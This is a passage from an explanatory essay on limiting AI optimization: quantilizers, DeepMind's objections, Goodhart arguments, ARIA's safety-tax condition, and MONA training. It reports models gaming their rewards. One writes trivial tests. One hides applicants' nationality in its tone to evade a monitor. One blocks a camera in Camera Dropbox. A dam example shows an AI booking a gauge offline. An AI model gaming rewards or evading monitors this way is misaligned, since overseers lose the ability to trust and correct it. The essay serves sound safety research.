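Much scheduling and dispatch resembles the first two rows. A delivery company can swap two stops, or a grid operator can start a generator ten minutes later, and the total cost hardly changes. Even where a milder choice gives up most of the possible gain, that gain may be a small part of the total. With *q* at 10 per cent, the dam's quantilizer averages £3.45 million a month, or 98.6 per cent of the maximum, while copying the operators would earn about 90 per cent. Mild choice can improve results when predictions are poor, as it did in Khattar and colleagues' robot tests with faulty simulators.

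Drug design is closer to the bottom rows because a candidate has to pass several tests at once. If 1 molecule in 1,000 binds to its target, 1 in 100 of those reaches the right tissue, and 1 in 100 of those is tolerable to patients, only 1 in 10 million is a usable drug. Chip layout can be similar when a design has to meet tight limits on timing, heat and area together. If the layout only has to work, acceptable options are much more common.

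In a contest, the opponent makes good options rarer by looking for the most damaging reply. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer based on human play would need a *q* of 1 in 10,000 or less to play it reliably. With a *q* of 10 per cent, it would choose the move at most once in 1,000 times.

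### When strong optimization is less dangerous

Strong optimization produced AlphaGo's Move 37, but the move was harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains that it was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules define winning completely, and a stone on the board affects nothing outside the game.

Proof search has almost the same advantage. If the formal statement is right, a sound checker tests for nearly everything people want from the proof, so searching a billion candidates has little unlisted harm to multiply. An AI that searches a billion candidate proofs on an isolated computer is therefore much less worrying than one that searches a billion gate schedules for a real dam.

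This applies to the finished proof, not to everything an AI might do to get it. An agent with internet access could copy someone else's work or break into a computer to search faster. A verified program is also riskier than a verified theorem, because people run it, which affects things the proof doesn't cover.

Drugs and chips fall in between. A molecule chosen for strong binding may be toxic in a way the score doesn't measure, but laboratory tests and clinical trials can rule it out before many patients take it. Developers can use strong selection if the later tests are independent and thorough. The dam has no such stage, because the first real test of a schedule is running it on the river.

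### DeepMind's objection

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts the intuition behind mild optimization, that finding a way to cheat usually takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. But it does not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth the loss in performance, because they restrict an agent's planning "uniformly", which weakens its useful plans as well as its harmful ones.

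The paper's preferred approach is to limit the kind of optimization. One option is to train agents to minimize their largest possible *regret*, the difference between what they earn and what they could have earned had they known the true state of the world. Suppose strong peaks earn the dam £3.4 million whatever the condition of the embankment. Two bursts earn £3.5 million if it is sound but lose £10 million if it is weak. The largest regret is then £0.1 million for strong peaks and £13.4 million for bursts, so the AI chooses strong peaks. This protects the embankment only because someone included its condition among the possibilities. The paper suggests that the purest versions of this approach would also reduce performance a lot, but that researchers can make the loss smaller.

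The other option is to shorten the period over which training rewards an agent for planning ahead, and have people judge the longer-term value of its actions. According to the paper, the limited-optimization approaches it discusses are generally untested in frontier systems, and this one is the notable exception. The paper gives no measurements for quantilizers or satisficers, so its objection to them is an informed expectation. That expectation seems right for drug design and contests, but weaker for dispatch, where a tenfold factor may cost only 1 or 2 per cent of revenue. Designers can also choose a different *q* for each task.

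### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and profit from it afterwards. MONA scores each action only on:

immediate reward + approval

An overseer sets the approval for each action by predicting how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

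Suppose the dam's flood limit applies only while the town gauge is reporting. An AI trained on total revenue could learn to book the gauge for maintenance on Monday and make a large release on Tuesday. Under MONA, Monday's booking gets no credit for Tuesday's revenue. The engineers have no reason to reward the booking unless the gauge needs repair, so they can prevent the trick without detecting it.

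Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which a trivial program could pass. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

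In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hid nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so the only reward it gave up was what it could have gained by breaking the rule.

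The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, the agent could push both in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates from the original team's released results for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to the trick 91.5 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

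Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized in this setting. With perfect approval, the most short-sighted agent behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, short-sighted agents tended to fail at the task and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. In practice, designers would have to find that horizon without being able to recognize every trick an agent might use.

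### What MONA costs and what it misses

Training with MONA almost always yields less measured reward than ordinary training, because it gives up both good and bad plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's Move 37 this way. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm, and proposed it for much more capable systems.

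Performance also depends on the quality of the approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a model that had learned to predict intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This small pilot used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain much of the failure. The result is also weak evidence that the method prevents cheating, because the agent rarely finished the task.

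Letting approval depend on results would improve performance, but it can bring the cheating back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each rewritten application by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to signal the nationality through the tone of its rewrites, because this helped the copy decide correctly.

MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. At the dam, shutting the turbines overnight earns money within a day and kills fish the same night, so short-sighted training doesn't discourage it. A quantilizer limits such harm if the operators rarely cause it, while MONA prevents schemes that depend on several steps. Designers could use both, but they would then lose some performance to each.

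### An unknown breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, even if it reduces performance. The paper reasons that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it reaches the best solution. The objective itself also only approximates what people want.

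Whether these gaps stay harmless under stronger optimization depends largely on how heavy their tails are compared with those of the real goal. Nobody can measure this in advance because nobody can write down the real goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point beforehand and should either stop training early enough to leave a margin or restrict the model's size.

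This is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be. A margin before an unknown breaking point may be too small, or so large that it loses most of the benefit. Their view that severe failure is a plausible default is less certain than the need for caution, since Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two reward models they tested. A quantilizer doesn't require locating the breaking point, because its limit is based on what people know about harm under the base distribution. This helps only where the base distribution is well studied and *p* is not too small.

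Marklund and colleagues' theorem supports limited optimization in principle, but they accept that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. They would like researchers to explore objectives that keep changing as the AI works, with people giving feedback on what it does and the AI asking when it is unsure. At the dam, an ecologist could add the river to the objective after seeing the first low-water nights, but the fish would survive only if this happened before the next spawning season's eggs dried out.

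### ARIA's 5 per cent condition

Even a reasonable performance cost may be too high if competitors refuse to pay it. In the 2024 plan for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple modelled this as a game between two players who each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. The mainstream design has a higher risk of an accident, and the players are in a race. For an agreement on safe designs to hold, the plan needed four things:

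1. People agree that AI can be developed and used within quantitative safety guarantees.
2. Systems built this way can eventually defend humanity well enough against rogue AI.
3. This takes less than 15 years.
4. Meanwhile, the safeguarded systems deliver more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a small share could be enough. Suppose unconstrained AI would earn a player 100 during the wait and 500 afterwards, but an accident would destroy everything. Safeguarded AI would earn 5 during the wait and the same 500 afterwards, with no risk of an accident. Keeping the agreement is then worth 505. Breaking it is worth 600 multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident, so the player gains by breaking it only if they think the risk of an accident is below about 16 per cent. If the wait were twice as long, with earnings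 of 200 and 10, that threshold would rise to about 27 per cent. The example leaves out any advantage from winning the race, which would make breaking the agreement more tempting.

The 5 per cent is therefore a condition in a model, not a measurement of what safeguarded systems can earn. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an online discussion of the plan, doubted that a "95% safety tax" would be attractive enough to spread on its own, and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement. By 2026 such international agreement looked less likely, so Ammann turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

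The condition applies to the whole economy, so mild optimization could meet it while performing badly at some tasks. If a fifth of AI's potential value came from work like dispatch, and mild optimization kept 98 per cent of that value, this work alone would provide almost 20 per cent of the total. Proof search could add more without mild optimization, since a checker can verify most of what matters in a proof. But a company whose profits depend on finding one molecule in 10 million would benefit little from good average performance across the economy, and would have the strongest reason to optimize harder.
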